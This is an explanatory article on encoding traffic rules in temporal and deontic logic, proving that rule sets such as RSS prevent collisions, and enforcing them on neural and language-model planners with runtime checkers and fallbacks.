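More than a third of the drivers broke the distance rule, although its parameters were lenient. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the front one. When both cars travel at 25 metres per second, their formula requires a gap of only 9 metres, compared with 78 in the RSS example. The required gap is larger when the rear car is faster, for example 29 metres for a car at 35 metres per second behind one at 30. With RSS's more cautious parameters, far more drivers would have broken the rule.

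A car that obeyed every formula would therefore drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues do not think this need slow traffic down, because driverless cars react faster than people. But the difference makes traffic recordings a poor test of whether a formula is correct. When many drivers violate a formula, either they are breaking the law or the formula is stricter than the law. Lawbreaking is the obvious explanation if the formula encodes a posted speed limit, but it could be either if the formula encodes an unposted safe distance, and only lawyers and courts can settle which.

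### Right of way at junctions

Mistakes about priority caused 17.6 per cent of German car accidents in 2019, compared with 16.1 per cent for driving too close. In their 2022 study of junctions, Maierhofer and colleagues converted traffic signs into numerical priorities. A car going straight on along a priority road scores 5, a car on a road without signs 3, a car at a give-way sign 2, and a car at a stop sign 1. The car with the higher number goes first, or the car on the right if the numbers are equal.

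The law also forbids drivers to "endanger" others at a junction, a term that needs a measurable definition. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote one using court decisions and a legal commentary. The ego vehicle endangers another car if its presence in the area where their paths cross makes a car within 15 metres behind it brake at 1 m/s² or more. It also endangers the other car if it is in that area less than a second before the other car arrives or less than half a second after the other car leaves. A computer can check these conditions afterwards from a recording, but the ego vehicle has to predict them while driving.

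The stop-sign rule shows why LTL is not enough, because it includes a duration:

$$G\Bigl(\bigl(\text{passing the line} \wedge \text{stop sign} \wedge \neg\,\text{traffic light}\bigr) \Rightarrow O\bigl(G_{[0,3]}(\text{line just ahead} \wedge \text{standing still})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Under the stop rule, a car may pass the line only if it has already stood still within a metre of it for three seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on drone recordings of two German junctions. Almost all drivers gave way correctly, and about 90 per cent of vehicles satisfied the stop rule. Most vehicles in the recordings satisfied it automatically because they never passed a stop sign, so the rate among drivers who did pass one must have been much lower. Many of these drivers rolled slowly across the line, and others stopped on it or just beyond it.

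In a separate test with simulated vehicles that behaved randomly, 18 per cent of the vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. Because the behaviour was random, the figure does not measure how often people run red lights.

### When rules have exceptions or conflict

A car has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane, and a solid white line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. The ego vehicle must not cross the line, but it cannot get past without doing so.

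One solution is to write the exception into the formula, as Maierhofer and colleagues did for cut-ins. The rule becomes "always, if the car crosses a solid line, its lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear". This works well for a few known exceptions, but each new one means rewriting the formula. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is often intractable.

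Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions more as a lawyer would. "Deontic" means that it deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it. For the broken-down car, someone might write three rules:

- If the line is solid, crossing it is forbidden.
- If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, crossing is permitted. This overrides the first rule.
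- If an oncoming car is near, crossing is forbidden. This overrides the second rule.

Adding another exception means adding a rule and stating which rules it overrides, without changing the rest. Researchers who encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, also used priorities among rules to settle exceptions and conflicts, according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021). This approach produces a verdict with reasons, which suits a court. But the basic logic doesn't measure time or robustness, so it doesn't help a planner choose between a brief crossing and a long one.

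Another approach is to use a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance. If the car cannot satisfy them all, it breaks the less important ones. Manas and colleagues give the example of ranking collision avoidance above staying in the centre of the lane. A rulebook may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. If "stay in the lane" and "do not hold up traffic" are unranked, waiting behind the broken-down car and driving round it each break one rule, and neither is better. A later version avoids such ties by grouping the rules into classes and ranking every class.

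Rankings and exceptions have different consequences for liability. If the law permits crossing the line to pass an obstacle, a driver who does so breaks no rule. But a car that crosses because its rulebook ranks progress above lane-keeping does break a rule, and whoever wrote the ranking has to justify it. It is therefore better to encode the law's exceptions as exceptions and to keep rankings for conflicts that the law does not settle.

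### Choosing the least serious violation

Halder and colleagues put all the rules in one strict order and compare trajectories lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The most important rule decides, and each lower rule matters only if the trajectories tie on every rule above it. They calculate each rule's penalty from its robustness, with no penalty if the robustness is zero or positive and otherwise a penalty equal to the size of the violation.

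Ordinary robustness measures only the worst moment of a trajectory. Two trajectories that cross the line by the same distance therefore get the same value, even if one returns to the lane at once and the other never does. Halder and colleagues use a version that also accounts for how long a violation lasts.

They also round costs to a small number of levels. With exact costs, a trajectory with costs of 3.005 and 100 on two rules would rank above one with costs of 3.006 and 2, despite seriously violating the second rule, because the second cost matters only when the first costs are equal. Rounding makes the first costs equal, so the trajectory with the lower second cost ranks higher.

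For the broken-down car, they rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the rounded costs in that order, a single score preserves the ranking:

$$s = 32c_1 + 4c_2 + c_3.$$

Lane cost is at most 3 and progress cost at most 6 in this example, so no amount of lane violation can outweigh one level of progress, and nothing can outweigh a collision.

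| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the car and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass it without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass it with the most progress, without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane behind it | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in the lane and hit it | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Under this ranking, the best choice is to pass the broken-down car and return to the lane, as most people would. If staying in the lane ranked above progress, the best choice would be to wait behind the car, however long that took. In their larger tests, Halder and colleagues used twelve rules, with lane-keeping sixth and keeping to the schedule last, so the ego vehicle would wait. A strict order is easy to read, but it cannot express the ordinary judgement that a small breach of one rule is worth a large gain on another.

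The main advantage of a single score is speed. Halder and colleagues tested their method on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios against the usual one, which optimises for one rule at a time in order of importance. Their method took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the usual one. The usual method found no solution in 51.3 per cent of scenarios, and in the rest the two did almost equally well. Some of these failures may be due to the solver used for both methods, which tries random trajectories and, for the usual method, discards any that do worse on a rule already optimised. Against five other solvers, theirs found an equally good or better trajectory in 74 to 93 per cent of scenarios.

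At one simulated junction, the ego vehicle moved out of its lane to let an ambulance pass, returned, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front. The method has not yet been tested on a real road. It predicts that other vehicles will keep their current velocity, and it takes 0.38 seconds to make a plan, which is still too slow to replan every 0.2 seconds as the simulation did. Halder and colleagues intend the method as a last resort for when the car can find no lawful trajectory, and they want a person or a separate program to approve each deliberate violation.

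### Translating the law with language models

Encoding rules by hand requires people who understand both law and logic, and a traffic code contains many rules, so researchers have tried to automate the work with language models. According to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), an early system called TR2MTL used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to translate rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into MTL. The model works through each translation in steps, and a person checks the result. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) describe TR2MTL's reported accuracy as strong on a curated set of rules, but they wanted to remove the need for human help.

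Their own test used 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. One of these rules says that a driver on a road with such a line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. The text leaves a lot unstated, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. In their method, the model first identifies who is doing what and whether the rule is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. It then describes the scene, including the unstated facts, before writing the rule in logic and explaining it. The finished rule for this example forbids using the oncoming lane to overtake, but not overtaking in general.

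The output is in Prolog, a logic programming language, not temporal logic. Using GPT-4.1, the method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. Direct translation from ordinary language, with 19 worked examples, got 12 right, and translation from a simplified, less ambiguous form of English got 11. With only 20 rules, all about one marking, these differences are small, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. But even an error rate much lower than the method's 25 per cent would be too high for a car that acted on the formulas without anyone checking them.

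Checking is difficult because a wrong formula can look right. Suppose a model writes $F$ instead of $G$ in the distance rule, so that the car must eventually keep a safe distance rather than always keep one. On the readings of 80, 79, 77 and 79 metres, the robustness without the cut-in exception would be 2 instead of −1. A car that tailgated for most of a trip would pass if it once left enough room. Human review may not reliably catch such errors, as Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL. Test traces with known verdicts are a better safeguard. Maierhofer and colleagues built such scenarios by hand for all their junction rules, because recordings might not cover every situation.

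Manas and Paschke, in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), warn that language models can also invent content and respond slowly. The delay matters a great deal if the car consults the model while driving, but hardly at all if the model translates the law once, before the car is on the road.

### Rules that resist encoding

Permissions are easily lost when traffic law is translated into temporal logic. The driving system *SafeAuto* (2025) prompts a language model to extract obligations and prohibitions and to ignore anything a driver "may" do. This simplifies the output, since a permission on its own never requires any action. But many exceptions in traffic law are permissions. If the law forbids crossing a solid line but lets drivers cross it to pass an obstacle, a translation that omits the exception leaves the car stuck behind the obstacle.

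Rules about position are also awkward to write, because the temporal operators refer only to time. Authors usually express positions with predicates such as "in the same lane" or "to the left of", which they have to define separately. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) instead add operators for front, back, left and right, and names for individual vehicles. A formula can then state directly that one vehicle is always two places ahead of another. However, their logic divides the road into a grid of cells, which is too coarse to distinguish a gap of 78 metres from one of 77. They recommend it for planning manoeuvres on motorways and for generating test cases.

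Other rules depend on people whose behaviour is hard to reduce to a few predicates. The published junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and assume that nothing blocks the ego vehicle's view. Human drivers rely most on judgement in some of these situations. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules in the literature. Five years later, Manas and colleagues still described encoding a whole traffic code as arduous, and noted that researchers often start with one part, such as motorway driving or simple junctions.

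## Proving that the rules prevent collisions

A formula can be exact and still permit a crash, as the German distance rule does in the three seconds after a cut-in. A set of rules therefore needs a proof that vehicles obeying it cannot collide. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) explains how RSS makes such a proof manageable. The proof only has to show that no collision happens if all vehicles obey the rules. That they do obey is a separate assumption, which engineers and the law have to make true, so the proof needs no model of the ego vehicle's sensors, neural networks or planner.

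### From one safe moment to the next

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with the ego vehicle behind the lorry on a single-lane road. They prove by induction that it never runs into the lorry, however long the journey lasts. They divide the journey into stretches and show that any stretch that begins safely also ends safely.

1. At first the ego vehicle is standing still. RSS forbids it to set off while it is too close to the lorry, so the situation is not dangerous when it starts to move.
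2. It drives freely until the gap falls below the safe distance. If that never happens there is no collision, because the gap must become unsafe before the two vehicles can touch.
3. If the gap does become unsafe, the ego vehicle begins its proper response. The gap was safe until that moment, so there is still room to stop without touching the lorry.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again. If the ego vehicle comes to a stop first, it waits for a safe gap before setting off. Either way, it is back at step 2.

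The proof assumes nothing about the other driver except that the lorry never reverses and never brakes harder than its limit, so the result holds even if the ego vehicle is the only one on the road that follows RSS.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules to suit this kind of proof. Under another definition of careful driving, a seemingly harmless action might lead much later to an accident that was the car's fault. The planner would have to search far into the future to rule this out, instead of just checking the present gap.

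On a road with several lanes, the same argument applies to any two vehicles. The response continues until the gap along or across the road is safe again, or the vehicles have stopped approaching each other in one of those directions. Here the proof holds only if both vehicles comply, because a car that drifts sideways has to stop drifting.

### Why the vehicles come in pairs

The proof deals with two vehicles at a time, but the ego vehicle must meet its duties to all its neighbours with a single acceleration. Suppose the gaps to the lorry ahead and the van behind are both unsafe. After the response time, the ego vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or more because of the lorry, and at no more than 8 m/s² because of the van. Any rate between the two satisfies both duties, and more vehicles would not create a conflict.

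A small change to the rules could make them contradict each other. For example, the rejected duty to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake. It would still be true that no collision happens if everyone complies, but only because nobody caught between the lorry and the van could comply, so the theorem would lose its value.

### "Utopia" and hidden road users

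Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the argument to every pair and conclude that there are no collisions if all road users comply. They call this result "utopia". It is a check on the rules rather than a forecast about traffic, since if vehicles could collide while all of them obeyed RSS, nobody would be responsible for those accidents.

A driver cannot respond to a vehicle that is out of sight, so the proof handles hidden road users by a further induction, on distance. Two road users ten centimetres apart can always see each other, so they respond to each other properly. If two are further apart and a third blocks the view between them, the third is closer to each of them than they are to each other, and the proof has already covered those shorter distances. In the earlier case of the hidden stationary car, this means that the ego vehicle could have stopped in time if the car in front had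 complied too.

The written proof covers fewer situations than "Utopia" does. For blocked views, it covers only those blocked by another road user, although the paper's first example of a hidden car is one behind a building or fence. That gap can probably be filled, because RSS requires drivers to allow for a hidden car travelling at any reasonable speed and forbids them to exceed a reasonable speed themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also omit the derivations of the safe distances for oncoming traffic and sideways movement because they consider them straightforward. For junctions, they write only that it is easy to verify that the induction still holds. They define the proper response for car parks and pedestrians but give no separate proof for either.

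### Checking the proof by machine

In 2022, Hasuo pointed out that all existing proofs of RSS rules were written on paper and could easily contain human errors, especially when they covered complex traffic. A theorem prover reduces this risk because the program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. In each cycle of their model of two vehicles in one lane, the controller compares the gap with the safe distance. If the gap is safe, the controller picks any acceleration within the vehicle's limits; otherwise, it picks the proper response. The vehicles then move for up to one response time before the next check. Because the model leaves the exact acceleration open, the theorem covers every controller that stays within the limits.

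The proof depends on finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop keeps true. With $x_r$ and $x_f$ for the positions of the rear and front vehicles, the main part of the invariant is

$$x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} \le x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}.$$

The invariant means that if the ego vehicle braked as gently as RSS allows and the lorry braked as hard as RSS allows, the ego vehicle would still stop behind the lorry. At 25 metres per second, their stopping distances are 78 and 39 metres, so the invariant holds for any gap of at least 39 metres. The RSS gap of 78 metres leaves a margin of 39 metres, which one second of worst-case driving uses up. After that second, the ego vehicle is travelling at 27 metres per second and the lorry at 17, and the gap has shrunk to 73 metres, which equals the difference between their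 new stopping distances.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the RSS distance is the shortest possible. If the vehicles start even slightly closer, some behaviour the rules permit ends in a collision. A shorter safe distance therefore requires different assumptions, such as no acceleration during the response time.

Strauss and Mitsch proved the same two results for vehicles driving towards each other. Their formula makes both vehicles brake at the same minimum rate, whereas the original lets the vehicle on the correct side brake more gently. They treated the two directions separately, assuming that a vehicle must stop and change gear before it reverses. A vehicle needs no such stop between drifting left and drifting right, so the proofs do not carry over easily to sideways movement, and Strauss and Mitsch left that case for future work.

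Their paper prints the formula for following distance with the term $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}$ where the original has $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2$. The two terms are equal when the response time is one second. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², the printed formula gives a distance 3 metres too short for a response time of two seconds and 0.75 metres longer than necessary for half a second. No sound prover could have accepted both theorems for that formula, so the mistake is presumably in the paper and not in the file that KeYmaera X checked. An engineer who copied the printed formula would still get the wrong distance unless the response time was one second.

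Other researchers have verified parts of the car's software. Strauss and Mitsch cite a motion planner that Rizaldi and colleagues verified in 2018 using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) uses KeYmaera X on five versions of a controller for a car that stays in its lane. The requirement is that the car never exceeds a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. If the critical speed is zero, the position could be a stop line or the back of a stationary lorry.

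The controllers of Selvaraj and colleagues do not follow RSS, but the work shows why engineers might want a proof for each design. Attempting the proof revealed that small changes to the decision logic created dangerous edge cases. The proofs also produced a list of the assumptions each version needs, which engineers can use to define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work.

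### When the car sees the past

RSS allows for the time a car takes to respond, but assumes that the car gets the position and speed of every other vehicle without delay. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote the rules for a straight road so that each car's information about the others may be up to one response time old. Strauss and Mitsch's later model omits this delay. Its controller may wait before the next check, but each check uses exact, current values.

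If the ego vehicle's information about the lorry is a second old and the vehicle takes another second to respond, it begins to brake two seconds after the gap became unsafe. With a two-second response time, the RSS formula requires a gap of 120 metres instead of 78. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars using the original distances with delayed information would crash.

Counting the sensing delay as part of the response time may not fix this. RSS limits a car's acceleration only once the situation is dangerous, and a car that has not yet detected the danger might be accelerating harder than the formula allows. Roohi and colleagues are unsure whether a safe distance exists unless the rules also limit speed and acceleration at other times.

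Roohi and colleagues left these questions open as a challenge for automated verification tools. The tools would have to determine whether the rules prevent collisions, whether anyone can follow them, and whether both answers still hold when there are small errors in position. They would also have to show that every accident has at least one responsible party. This is in doubt because two cars with different delays may calculate different times for when the danger began, and each may have complied according to its own calculation. In 2018, none of the nine tools that Roohi and colleagues examined could even express the problems.

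Writing the rules out precisely also exposed faults in their wording. Read literally, the version of RSS published at the time never allowed a rear car to move forward again once it had stopped in a dangerous situation.

### Helping to cause someone else's crash

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) studied what follows from the duties in RSS, leaving aside distances and speeds. They used a deontic logic that distinguishes between what a car ought to do, what it can do, and what it ensures will happen. They formalized the first three of the five RSS rules and the permission to change lanes without waiting for a perfect gap. They left out the rules on poor visibility and evasive action, which they found too vague.

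Even the short rules needed additions. If "right of way is given, not taken" only forbids drivers from taking priority, everyone at a junction can obey it by waiting forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added a rule that the drivers as a group must give priority to one of them.

Their main objection is that RSS treats vehicles in pairs. Suppose a car brakes repeatedly for no good reason, the driver behind brakes too, and a third car runs into the second. RSS holds the first car responsible only for its own collisions, so it does not forbid this braking. In their logic, a car brings about a crash if it could refrain from doing so and chooses not to. They conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

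This is consistent with "utopia", because both drivers behind could have stopped if they had kept their RSS distances. But the recordings of German motorways showed that many real drivers do not keep them. A driverless car in that traffic could set off a collision without breaking any of the pairwise rules.

### Guaranteeing that the car gets somewhere

The basic proper response to a vehicle ahead is to brake, if necessary to a standstill, which could leave the car stationary in a motorway lane. If fog puts the car outside its operational design domain, it should pull over instead. Pulling over takes several manoeuvres, and the car has to end up in a particular place. Hasuo and colleagues therefore developed goal-aware RSS, an extension in which a rule can guarantee that the car reaches a goal as well as avoiding collisions.

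Haydon and colleagues, who include Hasuo, describe the logic behind it. It extends Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method of proving computer programs correct, with differential equations for the motion of vehicles. Its statements have the form

$$\{A\}\;\alpha\;\{B\} : S.$$

This means if $A$ is true at the start and the car carries out the program $\alpha$, the program will finish with $B$ true, and $S$ will be true throughout. For pulling over, $S$ is that the car does not collide with anything, and $B$ is that it has stopped at the chosen place. $A$ is the condition the car must check before it begins. Since the program has to finish, a car that waited forever for a gap in the next lane would not satisfy the statement, even if it never collided with anything.

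Researchers can prove that a long manoeuvre reaches its goal by proving each part separately. If changing lane takes the car from condition $A$ to condition $B$, and braking takes it from $B$ to $C$, then the two together take it from $A$ to $C$. Suppose the car must stop at a certain point on the hard shoulder by braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. Braking takes 50 metres, so the car must finish moving onto the shoulder at least 50 metres before that point, at no more than 20 m/s. This requirement becomes the goal of the lane change, and the researchers can then work out what must be true before the lane change starts.

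### Turning across oncoming traffic

Haydon and colleagues used the same approach for a junction in a country where people drive on the left. The ego vehicle is turning right and an oncoming car is going straight on, both with a green light. They asked when the ego vehicle can safely respond to danger by braking as hard as possible. Braking this hard is sometimes unsafe because the ego vehicle may stop in the path of the oncoming car.

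The researchers described the position, speed and response timer of each car separately, and a program combined the six descriptions. The model counts a collision if both cars are simultaneously in the area where their paths cross. It follows the fastest and slowest ways the oncoming car could drive, which cover everything in between. An algorithm then works backwards from the collisions to find a condition on the starting positions and speeds that rules them out. This took a couple of minutes, with the help of some simple facts the researchers supplied.

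Simulations tested whether the condition was too strict. They covered 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each run eight times with the oncoming car's acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s², for a total of 23,328 runs.

| Result over eight runs | Starts that met the condition | Starts that did not |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 2,296 | 62 |
| At least one collision | 0 | 558 |

The proof had already guaranteed the zero, because the simulated cars obeyed its assumptions. The 62 false alarms make up 10 per cent of the starts that the condition rejected, so the rule is only slightly stricter than it needs to be. Some of those 62 starts may actually be dangerous, because an oncoming driver could behave in ways that the eight runs did not include. The number of collisions also varied widely among the dangerous starts, and testing could easily miss those that rarely lead to a collision.

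In these simulations, the oncoming car starts to brake 0.3 seconds after the ego vehicle enters the crossing area. That is optimistic for a human driver, since Intel suggests a response time of 2 seconds for other vehicles. The model also assumes that both cars stay in their lanes, and it leaves out all other road users, including pedestrians. Having the ego vehicle accelerate out of the way instead of braking would require a different condition with its own proof.

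### What the proofs cover

Hasuo proved that a car avoids collisions throughout a journey if, at every moment, it either meets the condition of some proven rule or is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition held. The theorem assumes that other road users keep to their part of each rule. It also requires a set of rules with no gaps, which Hasuo expects to take enormous effort because each driving scenario needs its own proof. He still thinks the work is worthwhile because a rule proved correct stays correct and can be used for decades.

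None of the proofs in formal logic described here covers all three of lane changes in ordinary traffic, pedestrians and hidden road users. Only the original pen-and-paper argument is meant to cover them all, and it omits many steps.

| Scenario | Argument on paper | Result in a formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Following in one lane | Full proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, restated by Hasuo | Strauss and Mitsch: no collision, and no shorter distance is safe |
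| Oncoming vehicle in the same lane | Induction given, derivation of the distance omitted | Strauss and Mitsch: the same two results, if both vehicles brake at the same minimum rate |
| Stopping or slowing by a set point | Not treated separately | Selvaraj and colleagues: five controllers, not based on RSS |
| Sideways movement between lanes | Induction given, derivation of the distance omitted | Left for future work by Strauss and Mitsch |
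| Junctions | Induction said to carry over | Haydon and colleagues: one turn across traffic, with hard braking as the response |
| Pulling over | Not covered | Goal-aware RSS: no collision, and the car reaches its goal |
| Hidden road users | Induction on distance, if another road user blocks the view | None |
| Pedestrians and car parks | Definitions, no separate proof | None |
| Delayed observations | Not covered | Roohi and colleagues: stated as open problems |

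## Enforcing the rules on a learned driving system

The proofs apply to cars that obey the rules, and training a neural network to drive does not guarantee that it will obey them. Engineers therefore usually put a small program, called a checker, between the learned planner and the car's controls. The planner proposes a manoeuvre, and the checker tests it against the rules. If the manoeuvre passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the car carries out a fallback, a simple manoeuvre such as braking that engineers have already proved safe.

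Control engineers call this a simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) explains why its safety proof can treat the planner as a black box. The proof needs only a safe fallback and a checker that hands over control in time, and neither depends on how the planner works. An RSS rule's condition determines when the checker switches, and its proper response is the fallback.

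### One braking decision

Suppose the ego vehicle is 70 metres behind the lorry, both are travelling at 25 metres per second, and a neural network has to choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. It gives accelerating the highest score.

The simplest checker compares the gap with the RSS distance. The gap is shorter than 78 metres, so the proper response begins whatever the network proposed. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a finer check, which takes the proposed action into account. If the car repeats the check at least every $T$ seconds and the proposed acceleration is $a$, the gap must be more than

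$$\frac{v_r^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} + \left(1 + \frac{a}{a_{\text{min,brake}}}\right)\left(v_rT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right).$$

The first two terms give the gap the ego vehicle needs if it brakes at once. The last term adds the room it uses up by following the proposal for $T$ seconds first. (The formula changes slightly if the car would stop within that time or brakes harder than the minimum.) With $T$ at 1 second and the usual braking figures of 4 and 8 m/s², the results are:

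| Proposed action | Gap needed | Verdict at 70 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 78 m | Rejected |
| Hold speed | 64 m | Accepted |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 39 m | Accepted |

When the check rejects an action, a monitor replaces it with the fallback, so the car brakes. A shield instead picks the highest-scoring action that passes the check, which might be holding speed.

Suppose the car holds its speed and the lorry brakes at 8 m/s². A second later, the gap is 66 metres and the lorry has slowed to 17 m/s. Holding speed would now require a gap of 85 metres, while braking requires 60, so the checker allows only braking. Braking at 4 m/s², the car stops 6 metres behind the lorry.

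The shorter gaps in the table depend on the car accelerating no more than commanded, an assumption Intel was unwilling to make in its RSS program.

### Testing and verifying a neural network

Prebet and colleagues trained a network in a driving simulator called highway-env, then tested it 1,000 times behind a car that made emergency stops. Every run started from a state in which braking could still prevent a crash. The unaided network crashed in 99.6 per cent of runs, but it never crashed with either a monitor or a shield. The shield held the car's speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps, which the monitor never did.

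The network drove badly in this test because cars in the training simulation rarely brake hard. It had also learned that its own brakes always work at full strength, although the specification allows weaker braking.

Engineers can also try to prove that the network never chooses an action the checker would reject, so that the car would need no checker on the road. When Prebet and colleagues tried this, their verification program found 14,917 regions of possible inputs in which the network chose wrongly. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic, and the car could have avoided all of these crashes by braking.

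They then trained a second network with many more emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. The verification program still found 11,059 faulty regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic. The test runs had therefore missed thousands of dangerous situations, as a long test drive might.

The second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and analysing it took 1.9 hours. Analysis time grows exponentially with network size, so a checker in the car is much more practical for a large planner.

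### Predicting everything that others could lawfully do

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) avoids the need for a separate proof for each driving scenario by having the car verify each plan as it drives. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. For each road user it has detected, the car calculates every place that person or vehicle could occupy at each future moment. The calculation allows for errors in the measured positions and speeds.
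2. The car takes the first part of the planner's intended path and adds a fail-safe trajectory, which ends in a safe state such as standing still on the hard shoulder.
3. It checks that the combined path never overlaps with the space others could occupy, even if it strays slightly from the plan.
4. If the path passes, the car drives the first part and repeats the cycle. If it cannot find a new path that passes, it follows the fail-safe trajectory stored from the previous cycle.

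If the car starts with a verified fail-safe trajectory, it always has one available, by the same kind of induction as in the RSS proof. When a proposal fails verification, the car need not switch to the fail-safe trajectory immediately. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the planner first moves the intended acceleration gradually towards that of the fail-safe trajectory, until the path passes verification.

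The calculation initially covers only lawful behaviour, so it assumes, for example, that nobody reverses along a lane or moves into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the car stops assuming that this driver will obey it. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the result "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident provided that others obey traffic rules. They tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic, and the car executed only safe trajectories even when its planner did not take other road users into account.

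Pek and Althoff (2021) developed fail-safe trajectory planning further in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. In driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, they showed that the verification can run in real time.

The main difficulty is that the predicted regions grow quickly. If a car on a motorway can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², its possible positions cover a stretch of 8 metres after one second and 72 metres after three. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that these regions can eventually block the whole road, so they verify only a short part of the planned path and leave the rest unchecked until later cycles. A gentle fail-safe stop is more comfortable than a hard one but takes longer, so the self-driving car must predict further ahead and is more likely to have to replan.

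### Checking a language model's decisions

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies this method to GPT-4o, a language model that chooses the car's manoeuvres. The model receives a written description of the traffic and returns three actions in order of preference. A program translates each action into temporal logic and, if required, adds traffic rules. It then calculates all the states the car could reach while performing the action without hitting anyone. It rejects the action if no such states remain at any point in the planning period.

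In one test, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The set of safe states became empty after 2.4 seconds, because the car would have run into the vehicle ahead. The model's second choice, changing lane at a steady speed, would also have led to a collision.

The third choice, slowing down in the same lane, was safe but unlawful under the encoded German rules. The car was travelling too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which the rules allow only for a good reason. The program therefore rejected all three actions and brought the car to a stop. This was lawful because a fail-safe stop is a good reason for braking under the encoded rule.

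GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 25 metres per second travels 139 metres in that time. The safety check took 0.033 seconds. If an answer comes too late or makes no sense, the car uses its fail-safe trajectory, so a slow model makes the car less useful but does not invalidate the safety argument.

### Using more than one fallback

Eberhart and colleagues combined two fallbacks. The first uses goal-aware RSS to pull onto the hard shoulder, and its proof assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. If they don't, the second fallback applies the ordinary RSS response and brakes. The car may then fail to reach the shoulder, but it still avoids collisions, provided nobody hits it from behind.

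In one simulation, the ego vehicle was travelling at 14 metres per second and had to stop on the shoulder 180 metres ahead. The first fallback took over from the main planner and began to accelerate to merge in front of a car in the next lane. Another car then braked, and the second fallback slowed the ego vehicle. Once the braking ended, the first fallback resumed control and completed the merge. When the other car braked for longer and the stopping place was only 120 metres ahead, the first fallback merged behind the car in the next lane instead. None of the simulations ended in a collision.

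If control can be handed back, the car could switch between controllers forever. Eberhart and colleagues require a larger margin for returning to the previous controller than for leaving it. They also describe how to guarantee that the switching ends, either by limiting the number of switches or by using timers.

Another layered design, from *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), requires each driving behaviour to supply both a planned path and a fail-safe path. If the planned path is too risky, the fallback layers can use the fail-safe one.

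### What the proof takes for granted

The checker developed by Pek and colleagues works from a list of detected obstacles. It allows for errors in their positions, but it cannot predict the movements of a pedestrian the sensors miss altogether. It also needs an accurate map. If the map wrongly shows a two-way street as one-way, the checker's predictions may exclude an oncoming car that is driving lawfully.

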